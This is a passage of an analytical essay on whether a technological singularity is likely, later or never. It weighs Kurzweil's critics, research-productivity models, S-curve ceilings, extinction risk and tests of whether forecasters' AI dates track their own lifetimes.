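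Kurzweil expects no such gaps, because research into the next method increases as the old one nears its limit. The history of processors partly supports his view. According to Rieber, their clock speed stopped rising exponentially in 2004, but manufacturers put several processors on each chip, and calculations per dollar kept improving. Computer memory did worse. For about twenty years, the capacity of new memory chips doubled every year and a half. From 1998 it took two years to double, and between 2006 and 2010 it took four. Memory is an information technology, so restricting the law to information technologies doesn't remove this exception.

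### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that the problem itself would get harder. They rejected Kurzweil's date but accepted that a singularity might one day occur, though they expected it to be "a very long time coming".

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen and Greaves's reasoning. To get the software for human-level AI, people must understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that none of these would happen by 2045, mainly because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each further step is harder. As an example, they said that neuroscientists find more variation among neurons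 the closer they look (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). They added that major discoveries come irregularly and sometimes force scientists to reconsider what they thought they had settled.

Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near* and had cited only the 2001 essay. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes both sides at length, and the two men disagree on four main points.

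Allen and Greaves said that the law of accelerating returns was not a physical law and that laws like it "work until they don't". Kurzweil replied that the laws of thermodynamics also describe the combined effect of many unpredictable events. Nobody can predict where one gas molecule will go, but the behaviour of the gas is highly predictable. The comparison is weak because a gas contains an enormous number of similar molecules, and physicists can repeat experiments on it as often as they like. The history of computing contains only a few dozen important projects and has happened once.

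Kurzweil also said that Allen had confused a single paradigm, such as ever-smaller vacuum tubes, with the longer trend. This is a reasonable answer about computing, but it doesn't address the complexity brake, which is about how fast people come to understand the brain, and Kurzweil had no comparable record of that.

Kurzweil's third reply concerned the brain's complexity. He took Allen to be claiming that every structure and circuit in the brain was unique, and called this impossible because the design would require hundreds of trillions of bytes of information, far more than the genome holds. He concluded that the brain must repeat a smaller number of patterns many times, and estimated that the cortex contains about a billion similar pattern-recognising units.

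Although the genome limits the information in the brain's initial design, a short description can still be very hard to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, and people have studied their consequences for centuries. A genome also produces a brain only inside a living cell, through chemistry that the genome does not specify, and Kurzweil agreed that the translation from genome to brain was not straightforward. His argument makes the brain look finite and repetitive, which supports the undated claim, but it doesn't show how quickly scientists will work out the patterns.

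The last disagreement was about brain scanning. Allen and Greaves argued that a perfect scan would not be enough to simulate a brain, just as a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats the analogy. Kurzweil said he had never proposed copying a brain without understanding it. He wanted to learn how types of neurons and groups of neurons work, then use those principles in AI. He added that much of AI had advanced without them.

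Kurzweil said that he needed the principles, so the brake on theory could still slow his main route. Cannon (2011) argued instead, in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, that scanners let people simulate systems they do not understand. This approach avoids the brake, but people would need scans detailed enough to capture everything that matters, without a theory for working out what matters.

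Kurzweil's remark about AI without neuroscience has held up better than the rest of the exchange. The large models of the 2020s learned from text, images and practice, and their builders took little from brain science beyond the general idea of a network of simple units. Allen and Greaves had written that people could not create the software for a singularity without a scientifically deep understanding of cognition. The models acquired many human abilities without such an understanding, though this does not show that a singularity will happen. AI Impacts had already noted that the article gave too little evidence about rates of progress. To tell whether researchers will reach a singularity by a given year, somebody must measure both how fast they are progressing and how far they have to go.

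Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) suggested that in some fields each improvement of 1 per cent might be ten times harder than the previous one. If researchers' tools doubled in power every year, each step would take about 3.3 years. Results would therefore improve linearly even though the tools improved exponentially.

Skepticblog used the same idea to explain one of Kurzweil's favourite successes. Kurzweil likes to recall that biochemists who had read a ten-thousandth of the human genome in a year doubted that anyone could read all of it in 15. They were wrong because the last tenth of the genome was no harder to read than the first, so the work sped up as much as the machines did. Understanding the brain may get harder as the work advances.

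### How much harder ideas have become

The economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020) measured this kind of brake in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divided a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it and called the result research productivity. To count researchers, they divided research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so equipment counts as the number of people the same money would have hired.

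"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses Moore's law as its clearest case. The chip industry had kept to it since 1971, with steady growth of 35 per cent a year, continuously compounded. By 2014, the industry needed about 18 times as many researchers to achieve that growth. Research productivity had fallen by 6.8 per cent a year, so the industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep the same pace.

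"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity was falling in almost every area it examined. Corn yields grew steadily while the research behind them increased more than twentyfold on one measure. Across the US economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by roughly 5 per cent a year, to about one forty-first of its earlier level.

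Each researcher was adding far more transistors in 2014 than in 1971, because doubling 2,000 transistors adds 2,000, while doubling 2 billion adds 2 billion. This is one objection to measuring progress in percentages, but the law of accelerating returns requires the percentage growth rate to stay constant or rise, and chipmakers kept it constant only by hiring more people.

The growth equation for research shows how much chips would have improved if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level. If λ is 1, the exponent β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find, is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the growth rate of the technology. For chips that gives 6.8/35, or about 0.2. With constant research effort, chips in 2014 would have been about a thousand times better than in 1971, which is the level they actually reached in 1991. The actual improvement by 2014 was about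 three-million-fold.

For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.1. Research productivity fell more slowly there than in chips, but technology improved far more slowly, so each percentage point of improvement made the next one harder by much more than it did in chips.

### What happens if research effort stops growing

Suppose β is 1, λ is 1 and technology initially improves by 7 per cent a year. If research effort also grows by 7 per cent a year, it exactly offsets the rising difficulty and growth stays exponential. A thousandfold improvement then takes about 99 years, during which research effort also has to increase a thousandfold.

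If effort stays constant, the equation becomes

dA/dt = 0.07 × A₀

where A₀ is the starting level. Technology then gains the same amount every year, so it reaches 1,000 times the starting level after 999/0.07, or about 14,000 years. The first doubling takes 14 years, the second 29 and the third 57. By the time technology crosses the threshold, it is growing by 0.007 per cent a year.

The result depends strongly on β. With constant effort and the same initial growth rate, the time to reach a multiple K of the starting level is

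T = (K^β − 1)/(β × 0.07)

| β | Example | Wait for a 1,000-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ideas get no harder to find | 99 years |
| 0.2 | Transistors on a chip | 213 years |
| 0.5 | | 875 years |
| 1 | The worked example | about 14,000 years |
| 3.1 | The United States economy | about 9 billion years |

Nobody knows whether β would stay the same for even a few centuries, so the last figure is not a forecast. It is also sensitive to research effort. With β at 1, growth in effort of 1 per cent a year cuts the time for the thousandfold improvement from 14,000 years to about 500.

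In this example, progress never stops and technology crosses the threshold, but its returns no longer accelerate. Whether the crossing would count as a singularity depends on which of the three senses of the word is meant. It would not count in Kurzweil's sense, because he defines the singularity by the speed of change, and each doubling would take longer than the one before, with the last doubling before the threshold taking about 7,000 years. It could count in Good's sense, because the threshold might be the first machine able to design a better one. That machine could set off an intelligence explosion within a few years, even after 14,000 years of slow progress.

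### Whether AI researchers would remove the brake

AI researchers would increase the amount of research, though they would not by themselves make ideas easier to find. In the example, that increase could be enough. If AI raised research effort a thousandfold and kept it there, the wait would fall from 14,000 years to 14. The percentage growth rate would still decline throughout, but from a much higher starting point.

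Research productivity in chips falls by 6.8 per cent a year. At that rate, a smaller increase in research effort, of tenfold, could also keep Moore's law going for about 34 years if research effort were the only constraint.

The outcome changes again if the number of AI researchers keeps rising with the technology they work on. In the worked example, effort would then grow exactly as fast as ideas get harder to find, and growth would go back to a steady 7 per cent. The wait would be 99 years again. For growth to accelerate, the returns to research, r, have to be above 1. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of about 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the whole economy. So if better chips brought proportionally more AI researchers into chip design, their progress would speed up, while the same arrangement in the economy at large would leave growth slowing down. (The second comparison is too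 pessimistic in one respect, because a growing economy could also build more machines to run AI researchers on.)

Adding researchers cannot speed up every part of the work. Chip designers have to wait for a factory to make the chip, and biologists have to wait for cells to grow. In a passage reproduced on the blog Brothers Judd, Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" but rejects the idea that it would transform the world within seconds or days, because building hardware and running biological experiments take time.

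Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the size of this effect. If experiments that AI cannot speed up take half of a research project's time, even infinitely fast thinking can only double the pace. If they take a tenth of the time, the pace can rise at most tenfold. In the example with constant effort, the wait would fall from 14,000 years to 7,000 in the first case and 1,400 in the second. AI researchers might find ways to replace some experiments with simulations or to learn more from each one, and the wait would then depend on how much they could reduce the time spent on experiments.

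## When a late singularity becomes no singularity

A singularity that doesn't arrive by 2045 may never arrive, though believers who give up that date usually assume that waiting longer does no harm, since a singularity in 2145 or even 3045 would still be a singularity. If growth levels off below the threshold, no amount of time is enough. Human extinction or a permanent ban could also stop the work first, and each additional year of waiting is another year in which that could happen. Faster research could bring about a singularity before humans go extinct, but if growth has a ceiling below the threshold, people would only reach that ceiling sooner.

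### Where growth levels off

Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts with S-curves, argues that every natural process that seems to grow exponentially is really in the early part of an S-curve. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, uses the logistic curve, on which growth is proportional both to the level already reached and to the amount of growth that remains:

X = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

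M is the ceiling, t₀ is when the quantity reaches half of it, and a sets the steepness. When the quantity is at a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential curve is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p). The difference is 1 per cent when the quantity is at 1 per cent of its ceiling, 15 per cent at 13 per cent, and 100 per cent at the halfway point. Early data therefore provide almost no information about where the ceiling is.

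Modis tried to locate it another way. He interpreted Kurzweil's knee as the moment when a growing technology begins to affect society seriously, and argued that nothing has such an effect before it reaches about a tenth of its final size. In his three examples, American oil production, transistors per chip and world population, he placed the knee at between 7 and 13 per cent of the final size. Growth after the knee would then be only 7- to 14-fold, or three to four doublings, whereas Kurzweil's date of 2045 needed about thirty.

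Modis's transistor forecast has since proved wrong. He expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow at most eightfold. The latest chip on his graph, Intel's Poulson, has about 3 billion, so his ceiling was about 25 billion. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives 114 billion for the best chip of 2022. That chip joins two pieces of silicon, but each piece alone has more than twice as many transistors as Modis's ceiling allowed. Modis also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at about a third of the population within ten years. By 2024, about two-thirds of the world's people were online.

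Kurzweil's main reply to such arguments is that a new paradigm replaces each exhausted one. Modis answers that a series of S-curves fits inside a larger S-curve, which also levels off. He may well be right, but this doesn't show how high the larger curve goes. His own population projections illustrate the problem. Using data since 1950, he projected about 9 billion people by 2040, with growth nearly over. When he used data since the time of Christ, he got a ceiling of 1,750 billion, reached around the year 2700. He suggests that further S-curves might connect the two figures, in which case 9 billion would be the ceiling of only one of the smaller curves.

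Kurzweil expects his trends to reach physical limits only after the singularity, and physics allows this. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter points out that today's computers are so far from those limits that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would produce a vastly different world. He adds that engineering difficulties might stop progress much earlier.

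Modis expects a lower ceiling because people will stop wanting faster computers, as they stopped wanting thinner pocket calculators. He thinks computing will fall at least 25 orders of magnitude short of the 10⁵⁰ calculations per second that Kurzweil gives as an ultimate figure. But a machine that performed 10²⁵ calculations per second would still have 500 million times the capacity that Kurzweil estimated for one human brain in 2001. A ceiling rules out a singularity only if it lies below the threshold for one, and this ceiling could lie far above what Good's intelligence explosion would require.

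### Has change already peaked?

Modis also applied his method to the milestones of history. He assumed all major milestones are equally important, and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. Milestones that come closer together must therefore each bring more change. In 2012 he fitted both an exponential curve and the bell-shaped growth rate of an S-curve to 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. The exponential curve predicted the next three milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and infinite change in about 2022. The bell-shaped curve predicted the next two in 2033 and 2078.

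Modis later pointed out in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that the milestones expected from the exponential trend had not appeared, which is fair evidence against that particular exponential. But in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) counts AI as a new milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than his own forecast and 14 years later than the exponential forecast. He now expects the next milestone around 2050.

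His evidence that change has peaked is weaker. The last four milestones on his 2026 list are modern physics, nuclear energy and the transistor, the internet, and AI. The gaps between them are 46, 46 and 28 years, so on his own measure change was still speeding up at the end of the data. The decline appears only in the extrapolated part of his curve. The peak also moved from the mid-1990s in the 2012 analysis to AI in the 2026 one.

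Even if Modis is right, his argument is mainly about the twenty-first century. In 2012 he wrote that he would concentrate on the near future because horizons of several hundred years were better suited to fantasy. He also thought a new series of S-curves might begin around 2030. So despite its title, most of his chapter argues against a singularity by 2045 and leaves open whether one could happen later.

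### Limits on intelligence

Computers could keep getting faster while intelligence stopped rising. In 2016 Walsh expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that runaway growth in its intelligence would follow. One of his reasons is that each gain might be half the size of the one before, a pattern Chalmers considered, in which case intelligence would never pass a fixed level.

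This differs from slow progress because the gains have a finite sum. If the gains shrink more gradually, so that the second is half the first, the third is a third of the first, the fourth a quarter, and so on, their sum has no limit and the system will eventually pass any threshold. Starting with a gain of 50 per cent, however, it would need about 37 million generations to become ten times as intelligent. A defender of the undated claim could still call that "eventually", even though at one year per generation it would take longer than apes and humans have existed.

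Walsh thinks one of the best arguments against a singularity is that being good at a task differs from being good at improving oneself. Deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, had greatly improved speech recognition by 2016, but human researchers, not speech recognition programs, had improved deep learning. The example is now dated because AI coding agents speed up AI research, though Cunningham and colleagues estimate that they don't yet do so enough for progress to sustain itself. Walsh's distinction still matters because AI can help with research without driving progress alone.

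Walsh also sees no reason why improvement should take off at the human level. An advocate may reply that people are intelligent enough to build AI, so a machine as intelligent as a person could build a better one. Walsh objects that this assumes people are intelligent enough to build the first such machine, which nobody has shown. If they are not, waiting longer will help only if they become more capable, perhaps by using better tools.

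Some limits come from mathematics. If each extra item doubles the time needed to solve a problem, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items, and some problems have no general solution. But people face the same limits, so a machine could far surpass them without solving every problem. Walsh also acknowledges that AI often finds good approximate answers to problems too hard to solve exactly.

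Hutter considers whether intelligence has an upper limit. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and a formal version of this definition gives every agent a score between zero and one. An idealised agent called AIXI has the highest score, although no real computer could run it. By this measure, intelligence can't increase without limit. Skill at noughts and crosses is limited too, since a player who never makes a mistake cannot improve.

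The existence of a maximum does not show how close people are to it. Hutter doubts that they are near it but cannot rule it out. His chess example shows that apparent progress depends on the scale. As a program's score I approaches 1, its progress seems to almost stop. On the scale 1/(1 − I), however, the same program goes from 100 to 1,000 as I rises from 0.99 to 0.999. Hutter finds the first scale more natural for chess, but adds that a tiny advantage might decide who survives among highly intelligent competitors.

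### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad argues that the singularity's advocates have given too little reason to expect intelligence to grow quickly through several orders of magnitude. Since such growth would be extraordinary, he thinks we should give the singularity a low probability until somebody provides strong evidence for it. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. He doesn't claim that a ceiling exists, and he says his objections don't make a singularity physically impossible.

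Some of his reasons, such as bottlenecks and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, also explain why a singularity might be late. In medicine, for instance, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues in which exponential growth in computing brought only linear improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and models of oil reservoirs.

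The chess and Go results are less damaging than they look because Elo points, which measure players' strength, are a logarithmic scale. Every 400 extra points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in Elo points is an exponential rise in the odds. This argument doesn't apply to weather forecasts, because the usual measures of their accuracy aren't logarithmic.

If computing kept growing exponentially, linear improvement would eventually pass any fixed score. If computing grew only by a constant amount each year, each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. If every doubling added one point, the tenth point would take 512 times as long as the first. Scores would still have no ceiling, but an advocate who relied on time to raise them would have to wait extremely long.

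Thorstad then examines the positive arguments. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis by arguing that Alan Turing was only somewhat more able than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designs nothing important. Thorstad replies that one example from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* included a model in which intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. The model assumed that progress gets easier as machines get better, and Bostrom based this assumption on the claim that roughly constant effort had sustained Moore's law. But Bloom and colleagues found that the effort had grown eighteenfold.

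These objections are good reasons not to be confident in a singularity at any date, but they don't establish that it will never happen. Estimates of r, the returns to research, bear directly on the growth that Thorstad questions, and the range that Chan and colleagues cite still includes both an explosion and a slowdown. More time may allow researchers to find better evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

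### When the number of researchers falls

A ceiling can also come from a shrinking population. Most growth models assume that the population is constant or growing, but in many rich countries women now have fewer than two children on average, so the world's population may eventually shrink. *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), by the economist Charles Jones, models what would happen then. In his model, people produce all new ideas. If the population keeps falling at a constant rate, people produce fewer ideas each year, and knowledge approaches a fixed level as the population falls towards zero. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet.

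The example of technology that initially improves by 7 per cent a year shows how the ceiling arises. As before, λ and β are both 1, so constant research effort adds the same amount of technology every year. Now let effort fall at a rate of n a year:

dA/dt = 0.07 × A₀ × e^(−nt)

The solution is

A = A₀ × [1 + (0.07/n) × (1 − e^(−nt))]

As time passes, e^(−nt) approaches zero and A approaches A₀ × (1 + 0.07/n). If research effort falls by 1 per cent a year, the limit is 8 times the starting level, because all future research adds up to 100 years of work at today's rate, which would add 7 times the starting level.

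Technology reaches 5.4 times its starting level after a century, just over 7 times after two centuries and 7.95 times after five. It never reaches a thousand times its starting level, which it would have done after about 14,000 years with constant effort. Even if effort declined by only 0.008 per cent a year, which nobody would notice in a lifetime, technology would never reach that level.

Small errors in the threshold can have the same effect. In this example, technology would reach a fivefold threshold after 85 years and a 7.5-fold threshold after 264 years, but it would never reach an eightfold threshold. On an exponential curve, raising the threshold from 7.5-fold to eightfold would delay the date by a year.

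The ceiling also depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find:

| β | Example | Highest level if effort falls by 1 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ideas get no harder to find | 1,097 times the start |
| 0.2 | Transistors on a chip | 80 times |
| 0.5 | | 20 times |
| 1 | The worked example | 8 times |
| 3.1 | The United States economy | 2.7 times |

Technology passes the thousandfold threshold only in the first row, where it takes 433 years, compared with 99 years when effort is constant.

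Since the share of people who do research cannot rise for ever, the lasting remedies are to reverse the fall in population or to have machines do the research. Jones also found that if a society waits too long to adopt policies that would raise the birth rate to its best level, even the best policy leads to an empty planet. Automation can also come too late. If machines can take over research once technology reaches five times its starting level, people have enough time to build them. If that requires ten times the starting level, they do not, although they would have reached that level in about 129 years with constant effort.

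The world's population has not begun to decline. A 2019 United Nations projection, which Thorstad cites, had it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100 and perhaps falling afterwards. Modis, drawing on Hanson's argument that a shrinking population means less innovation, suggests that slower growth is enough to reduce the rate of change about 25 years later. Jones's model doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because a population that grows more slowly, or stops growing, still produces new ideas every year. In the worked example, only a lasting fall in research effort puts a finite limit on technology.

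### Surviving the wait

Human extinction would end the search for a singularity whatever the returns to research. If the chance of extinction is h per year and stays constant, the chance of surviving a wait of T years is

(1 − h)^T

| Chance of extinction per year | 20-year wait | 200-year wait | 2,000-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent | 99.8 per cent | 98 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 98 per cent | 82 per cent | 14 per cent |
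| 1 per cent | 82 per cent | 13 per cent | about 2 in a billion |

At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving the 14,000 years of the constant-effort example is about one in a million. The rate is only an illustration, though it is close to one well-known guess. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, including one in ten from AI. Without AI, his figures imply a risk of roughly 0.08 per cent a year. (He counts permanent collapse as well as extinction, and he treats the figures as rough.)

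The date of the singularity is uncertain too. If it has a constant chance s each year, the chance that it comes before extinction is approximately s/(s + h), where h is the annual chance of extinction. With h at 0.1 per cent, the singularity comes first 91 per cent of the time if the average wait for it is 100 years, half the time if the wait is 1,000 years, and 9 per cent of the time if it is 10,000. Halving both rates would double the expected wait but leave the odds unchanged. This supports Hanson's view that anyone who calls something "soon" should name the process it has to outpace.

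With a constant annual risk, however small, the chance of survival falls towards zero as the wait grows. But the risk may not stay constant. If it started at 0.1 per cent a year and halved every century, the chance of surviving for ever would be about 87 per cent, because the risks of all future years would add up to little. A very late singularity would then still be quite likely. People might also delay AI to make it safer, which could increase the chance of survival.

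The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008), in *The Singularity Is Far*, shared many of Kurzweil's hopes but not his schedule. Aaronson accepted that a singularity was compatible with the known laws of physics and said it might even happen "if humans survive long enough". He guessed that human-level AI would take many more centuries or millennia. He thought Kurzweil saw steady progress with occasional interruptions, while Aaronson saw a few fragile victories that people could easily lose. Earlier civilisations had collapsed and others had replaced them, but a modern catastrophe could cover the whole planet and leave no survivors to start again.

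Aaronson also thought that the more distant a goal is, the more likely people are to discover along the way that it was the wrong goal. For example, they might learn something about brains that makes uploading them to computers look foolish. Delay therefore makes a singularity less likely even without a disaster, because people can abandon the project.

In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky objected that Aaronson was treating ignorance of how to build AI as knowledge that it was far away. AI progress since 2008 makes a wait of millennia look much less plausible. Aaronson's point about survival doesn't depend on the wait being that long, but a shorter wait leaves less time for things to go wrong.

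### Collapse, extinction and bans

A collapse followed by recovery would only delay a singularity. Another commenter on Aaronson's essay, Michael Vassar, said that existing technology could cause a disaster that set civilisation back to the Middle Ages or even the late Neolithic, after which people might slowly recover. But he thought advanced nanotechnology or biotechnology could let small groups cause extinction. If he is right, the risk of extinction depends on which technologies people have as well as how long they wait for a singularity.

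Repeated collapses can make the delay enormous. Suppose that people need T years without a collapse to reach the singularity, that a collapse happens with probability c each year, and that every collapse sends them back to the beginning. The average wait is then

(e^(cT) − 1)/c

Suppose a civilization needs 200 years without a collapse to reach the singularity, and each collapse sends it back to the start. If the chance of collapse is 0.1 per cent a year, the average wait is 221 years, so collapses add little delay. If the civilization needs 1,000 years and the chance is 1 per cent a year, the average wait is about 2.2 million years. It would still get there eventually if nothing else could stop it, but an extinction risk of one in a million per year would reduce its chance of success to about 31 per cent.

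Vinge, who expected a singularity, described futures without one in a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* He suggested that people might never work out how to write the necessary software. Large software projects would keep failing, and demand for better hardware would eventually fade. He then sketched three scenarios. In "A Return to MADness", the great powers return to a Cold War-style nuclear stand-off, which ends in disaster. In "The Golden Age", people avoid disaster and use ordinary technology to become prosperous and secure. In "The Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers.

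Of the three scenarios, the golden age is the hardest to reconcile with the view that survival guarantees a singularity. People have peace, wealth and plenty of time, but they still can't solve the software problem. In the wheel of time, by contrast, a singularity may be possible, but people may never get a long enough uninterrupted period to reach it. A nuclear war could delay a singularity or permanently prevent it, depending on whether the survivors recover.

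A ban on superhuman AI that eventually fails is also only a delay. A ban with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year lasts 100 years on average and has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 500. To have a good chance of lasting for ever, a ban needs its yearly chance of failure to keep falling. If that chance started at 1 per cent and halved every 50 years, the ban would have about a 49 per cent chance of never failing.

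Hutter doubts that governments could easily impose such a ban, comparing the task with the slow response to climate change. He suggests that a singularity might already be unavoidable, though he regards disinclination as the most likely obstacle. Modis is more confident that societies restrain dangerous trends, even without planning to. He notes that annual road deaths in the United States stayed near 24 per 100,000 people for about sixty years from the mid-1920s, while the number of cars kept rising. But people had decades to adjust to cars and might have much less time to react to an intelligence explosion, so his example is more relevant to the slow period before an explosion than to the explosion itself.

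### When "later" still means "eventually"

If the only obstacle to a singularity is a constant extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, moving its date from 2045 to 2150 only modestly weakens the claim that it will eventually happen. The extra 105 years reduce the chance of surviving until then by about a tenth. Over several thousand years, the same risk would make failure much more likely than success.

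A later singularity remains likely only if the highest attainable level of technology is above the threshold. People or machines must also do enough research to reach that threshold, and if research effort keeps shrinking, they might never do so, even with unlimited time. Finally, the total risk of extinction, a permanent ban or a lasting loss of interest must stay small over the whole wait, either because the wait is short or because the yearly risk falls quickly enough.

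An advocate who replaces "by 2045" with "eventually" can still meet these conditions, but has to defend some assumption about speed. The chance of a singularity in a given millennium depends on how fast technology approaches the threshold compared with how fast research declines and risks accumulate.

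## Whether predicted dates follow the predictors' lifetimes

Good, Vinge and Kurzweil all named years they could hope to see. Critics suspect that advocates choose such dates because they hope a singularity will save them from death. If so, we can learn from the dates how long the advocates expect to live, but very little about technology. Tests comparing predicted dates with the predictors' ages have so far given this suspicion little support, though they used small and flawed collections of predictions.

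### From a conference talk to a law

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues expected to escape death by copying their minds into computers. She found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted the copying of minds into silicon, and compared the year each of them gave with the year that person would turn seventy. She presented the comparison in a 1993 talk, "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", at Ars Electronica, a festival of art and technology in Linz, Austria. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had supervised her as a postdoctoral student, attended the talk and wrote in a 2002 book that the years matched for every one of them. Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reproduces the passage.

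Nobody can check this result, because Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data. The Ars Electronica festival catalogue lists her under a different title, "Building Artificial Creatures". Brooks's passage leaves out how many people she plotted and how close the years had to be to count as a match.

Kevin Kelly, who had called the singularity a phantom of Kurzweil's graph, repeated the exercise in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007). He gathered all the predictions of the singularity that he and a researcher could find and compared them with the predictors' birth dates. He named his idea after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope and thought it also affected predictions about other technologies. The Maes–Garreau point is the latest date at which a prediction can come true within the predictor's lifetime. Kelly puts it one year before the person's expected death,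 so for someone with 40 years left it is 39 years away. His Maes–Garreau law is that most favourable predictions about future technology fall before that point.

Assuming the predictors lived to 100, Kelly found that about half of them, not most, expected the singularity before they died. Few people live that long, and a shorter lifespan could only lower the figure.

Kelly's law is also much looser than the pattern Maes reported. She found that predicted dates fell close to the predictors' seventieth birthdays, while his law covers any date before the predictor's death. A 25-year-old who expects a singularity next year fits Kelly's law but not Maes's pattern.

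One critic, who knew several of the people on Kelly's list, called the data terrible. Kelly gave 2004 as Nick Bostrom's prediction, though Bostrom had spread his probability over the whole century and beyond. For Eliezer Yudkowsky, he used the low end of a range from 2005 to 2020, which Yudkowsky had since withdrawn. He listed the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky under 2070, although Minsky had also said "5 to 500" years. Not all of these errors favor the law, since Yudkowsky's whole range fell within his likely lifetime and Minsky would have been over 140 in 2070. Kelly's omissions probably matter more. The critic named several well-known scientists and philosophers who expected superintelligent machines long after their own deaths, and suggested that Kelly had missed them because they did not use the word "singularity".

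### Tests on predictions of human-level AI

The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assembled a larger collection. Its researchers searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the predictor gave a range.

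Armstrong and Sotala tested the stricter version of the law, in which people predict that AI will arrive at about the time they themselves will die. They could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of these (22 per cent) fell within five years either side of the predictor's expected death, and they concluded that the law did not hold in their data.

Stuart Armstrong had reported a smaller version of the test in a post on Less Wrong, *AI timeline predictions*. Kaj Sotala had taken one prediction from each person and assumed that everyone would live to 80, or to their present age if they were already older. Six of the 37 people, or 16 per cent, came within five years. Sotala also published the individual results, which can be grouped as follows:

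| When the person expected AI | People |
|---|---|
| More than 16 years before their expected death | 8 |
| 6 to 16 years before | 7 |
| Within 5 years either way | 6 |
| 6 to 16 years after | 4 |
| More than 16 years after | 12 |

The three middle rows each cover eleven years. If people chose dates near the end of their lives, the central row would contain the most people, but the row before it contains more.

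The median prediction in this list nevertheless falls two years after the predictor's expected death. This seems to support Maes, but it could also be a coincidence. In a later version of the collection, the median predicted wait for AI was 30 years, and a fifty-year-old who expects to live to 80 has 30 years left. A middle-aged person who gives a typical answer will therefore name a year close to their own expected death, even without considering it.

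Sotala also tested Kelly's looser version of the law. Of the 65 predictions he could use, 31 put AI before the predictor's expected death and 34 put it after. When he counted only each person's first prediction, the figures were 19 before and 27 after. His method slightly biased the count against the law, because when he had no age for someone, he included the prediction only if the date was so late that the person would obviously be dead.

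Even with that correction, a share of about half means little without a comparison. A reader of Armstrong's post asked what share of predictions would fall within the predictor's lifetime if someone paired the ages and predictions at random. The reply was that the share looked roughly the same, judging by eye.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes an edited version of the collection. AI Impacts removed duplicates, the summary results of large surveys, and predictions made within ten years of another by the same person. It also added some missing predictions, which brought the total to 65, though not the same 65 that Sotala had used. The correlation between a person's age and the number of years until they expected AI was −0.017, so older people expected AI hardly any sooner than younger ones. If everyone expected to die at 80 and predicted AI for that year, the correlation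 would be −1, because each extra year of age would shorten the wait by a year.

### What the tests could have missed

If Armstrong and Sotala's 55 predictions were a random sample, the true share of predictions that fall within five years of the predictor's death would probably lie between 13 and 34 per cent. That is enough to reject the idea that nearly everyone predicts AI for the end of their own life, but not enough to detect a habit confined to one predictor in ten.

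The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. With 65 predictions, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.26 to 0.23. If half of all predictors named the exact year of their own death and the other half ignored their age, the correlation would be only −0.22, assuming that ages had a standard deviation of 13 years and that both groups' waits had the same average, but the second group's had a standard deviation of 40 years. The few people who expect AI in a century or two would hide most of the effect. Armstrong and Sotala's test would probably have detected a habit that common, since at least half of the predictions would have fallen within five years of the predictor's death.

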